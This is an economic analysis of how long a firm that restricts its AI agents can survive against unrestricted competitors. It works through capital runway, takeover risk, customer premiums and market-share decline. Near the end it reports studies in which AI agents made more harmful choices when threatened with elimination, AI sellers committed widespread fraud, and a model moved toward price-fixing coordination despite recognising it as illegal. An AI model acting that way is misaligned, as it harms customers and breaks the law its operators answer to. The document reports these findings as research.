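Suppose the bill collector has many rivals, clients choose on price, and free entry keeps the price equal to rivals' costs. Without the restriction, the firm's yearly costs would be $10 million, including a normal return of 6% on $3 million of capital. A gap of 1.5% costs it $150,000 a year. If it keeps paying its backers the full normal return, its capital lasts 20 years:

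years = capital as a share of yearly costs ÷ unit-cost gap

If AI work makes up 50% of a firm's costs and the restriction makes that work 20% more expensive, the firm's total costs rise by 10%. It loses $1 million a year, and its capital lasts three years. If earnings also swing at random, the average annual loss and average survival time stay the same, but most firms run out of capital in less than three years and a few last much longer.

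An owner who owes nothing to lenders can go without the normal return of $180,000 a year. That is more than the $150,000 annual cost of the smaller gap, so the firm still makes $30,000 a year and can stay open indefinitely. With the larger gap, going without the return lets the firm last a little under four years instead of three.

The assumption that capital is 30% of yearly costs is low for most sectors. Sales equal costs in this market, so the figures in the table's last column can replace the 30%. With the grocery figure, capital lasts 14 years at the smaller gap and about two years at the larger one. With the average for non-financial companies, it lasts 47 years at the smaller gap and seven years at the larger one.

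But firms can't spend all their capital on covering losses, because much of it consists of buildings and equipment, and some of it is borrowed. If the bill collector could turn only half of its capital into cash, it would last ten years with the smaller gap and 18 months with the larger one. Retained earnings can also overstate what firms have available to spend. American manufacturers had $4.86 trillion of them in early 2026, according to FRED's *Quarterly Financial Report* (2026), or about 58% of a year's sales. But these are profits kept over many years, and the firms have already spent much of them on factories and stock.

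In this market, the owner is more likely to leave the business than to drop the restriction, probably by selling or closing the firm long before the money runs out. A collector without the restriction earns only the normal return, so the owner would gain no more by dropping the restriction than by leaving. Dropping it becomes more tempting if the capital is tied up in equipment that nobody will buy, or if the owner wants to save the employees' jobs. If the owner sells the firm, the buyer will probably drop the restriction.

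### A market with few firms

When newcomers can't enter, a restricted firm can earn less and stay in the market. In the earlier two-firm market, where both firms earned 900 without a restriction, a unit cost 10% above its rival's would lower the restricted firm's profit to 860. But that example favors the restricted firm, because the price is four times the unit cost.

Railroads are a more realistic example, since a newcomer would have to buy land and lay track. Suppose a railroad with the average margin restricts its AI and can't pass any of the extra cost on to customers. A 10% cost gap lowers its margin from 31% to 24% and its return on capital from 14% to 11%, still well above the assumed normal return of 6%.

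An airline with the average margin is much less secure. A gap of 1.5% lowers its return on capital from 8.1% to 5.5%, and a gap of 10% turns its profit into a loss of about 5% of sales. Having few rivals on a route helps only if the fares leave enough profit to pay for the restriction.

The railroad would most likely survive with the restriction, though it might slowly lose share to a rival that reinvests more. The main danger is a takeover. A buyer who pays a 20% premium comes out ahead if the restriction costs the railroad more than a sixth of its profit, and a 10% gap costs it about 22%. In that case the railroad would more likely drop the restriction than keep it, unless its owners have enough votes to refuse a takeover. A 1.5% gap costs only about 3% of profit, too little to justify a takeover on its own.

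### Customers who pay for the restriction

A hospital may not want a collector to harass its confused patients. If every client pays extra for the restriction, the premium must equal the gap to close it. On a $100,000 contract, that is $1,500 for a gap of 1.5% and $10,000 for a gap of 10%.

If only some clients pay extra and the firm serves the rest at the ordinary price, it needs

premium = unit-cost gap ÷ share of sales to clients who pay it

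If a quarter of the firm's sales went to clients who value the restriction, it would have to charge them 6% more to cover the smaller gap and 40% more to cover the larger one. Few hospitals would pay 40% more, so with the larger gap the firm would do better to sell only to clients who value the restriction and charge them 10% more.

Clients also need proof that the restriction exists. Suppose an annual audit costs $50,000. That adds 0.5 percentage points to the premium for a firm with costs of $10 million, but 2 points if the firm shrinks and its costs fall to $2.5 million. The smaller firm would need a premium of 3.5% to cover both the audit and a gap of 1.5%.

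Clients who let AI do their buying may not get what they want. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets where sellers know more than customers about the service the customers need. Over repeated rounds, AI customers seemed to choose mostly on price, and AI sellers got away with widespread fraud. A hospital using a similar agent might hire the cheapest collector even though its managers would gladly pay for a more careful one.

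A firm that restricts its AI would more likely shrink until it serves only the clients who pay for the restriction. If those clients account for a quarter of the market's business, a firm that starts with half of the market can keep at most that quarter. It can then last as long as they keep paying, but it has to share them with any rival that adopts the same restriction.

### A market run largely by AI

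Now suppose AI does nearly all the collecting and demand is growing fast. Firms rent computing power, so their capital is only 20% of yearly costs, close to NYU Stern's figure of about 19% of sales for computer services companies. An unrestricted firm earns 60% on its capital, reinvests everything and can add agents as soon as it has the money.

The unit-cost gap is again 10%. Dividing it by capital as a share of costs gives a return gap of 50 percentage points, so the restricted firm earns 10%. If it also reinvests everything, its growth rate is 50 points lower. By the formula for market share, it then falls from half of the market to a tenth in about 4.4 years if growth is continuous, or 5.9 years if firms reinvest only once a year.

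A return of 60% would attract new firms. If they pushed the price down to rivals' costs, the restricted firm would be back in the market where exit was more likely, and its capital would last only two years.

Past growth rates suggest a much slower decline. The fastest response that Decker and colleagues measured, scaled down to a 10% difference in costs, is a difference in growth of less than four percentage points a year. At that rate, the firm would take almost 60 years to fall to a tenth of the market. The estimate of 4.4 years therefore holds only if AI removes most of what used to keep efficient firms from expanding.

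Customers might move faster than capital does. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, market concentration rose sharply when AI agents took part, and single sellers attracted the vast majority of customers. A restricted firm could lose most of its clients in far less than four years if its prices were higher than its competitors', though it could gain customers if its prices were lower for reasons unrelated to the restriction.

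In this market, the owners are more likely to drop the restriction than to let the firm shrink. The firm is profitable, so nothing forces them to close it, but they could earn 60% instead of 10% by deleting the rule. In the market where prices equal rivals' costs, owners could gain only a normal return by doing so. The firm's market share also falls to 38% after one year, which any outside investors would notice. If a charter prevents the owners from changing the rule, the firm is more likely to shrink.

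The restriction may also fail without anyone deciding to drop it. In *MemeEconomy*, the warning about survival raised the rate of harmful choices by about 15 percentage points on average, starting in the first round. *MemeEconomy* attributes the increase mainly to the threat of elimination, not to the reward or the threatening language. TechRepublic reports that Claude Opus 5 recognized that fixing prices could break American antitrust law but later moved towards similar coordination. Owners who tell their agents that the firm will close unless the agents recover more money may therefore weaken the restriction.

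### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time. The third column starts from the 1.5% gap in the market priced at rivals' costs, and the last column starts from the 10% gap in the market run largely by AI.

| Change | Basis | Years until capital runs out | Years to fall from 50% to 10% of the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Assumptions | 20 | 4.4 |
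| AI work is 1.7% of costs | WICPA, treating revenue as costs | 350 | 130 |
| AI work is 65% of costs | Tom's Hardware and assumed pay | 9 | 3.4 |
| AI work costs 1% more | Assumption | 100 | 88 |
| AI work costs 14% more | Calculated from El and Zou | 7 | 6.3 |
| Capital is 21.5% of costs | NYU Stern, grocery | 14 | 4.7 |
| Capital is 70% of costs | NYU Stern, non-financial average | 47 | 15 |
| Customers pay 1% extra | Assumption | 60 | 4.9 |
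| Firms reinvest half of their profit | Assumption | No change | 8.8 |

Doubling either AI's share of costs or the rise in the cost of AI work halves the time a restricted firm would last. AI's share matters more for comparing firms because it ranges from less than a tenth of 1% to perhaps 65%. Capital varies less, by about tenfold between grocery shops and railroads. The rise in the cost of AI work is the least reliable input, since the cost might fall instead.

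A small premium can matter more than any of these when the gap is small. With a gap of 1.5%, a premium of 1% triples the time until capital runs out, and a premium of 1.5% keeps it from running out at all. A premium of 1% hardly helps when the gap is 10%.

At today's average AI spending, a restriction would have to more than double the cost of AI work to push the bill collector into an accounting loss. But the table keeps AI's share of costs fixed for centuries, and planned spending roughly doubled between 2025 and 2026 alone. If the share started at 1.7%, doubled every year and stopped at 50%, a restriction that made AI work 5% more expensive would use up the collector's capital in about 16 years instead of 350. Spending is unlikely to double that many times in a row, but even with much slower growth, 350 years would be far too long an estimate.
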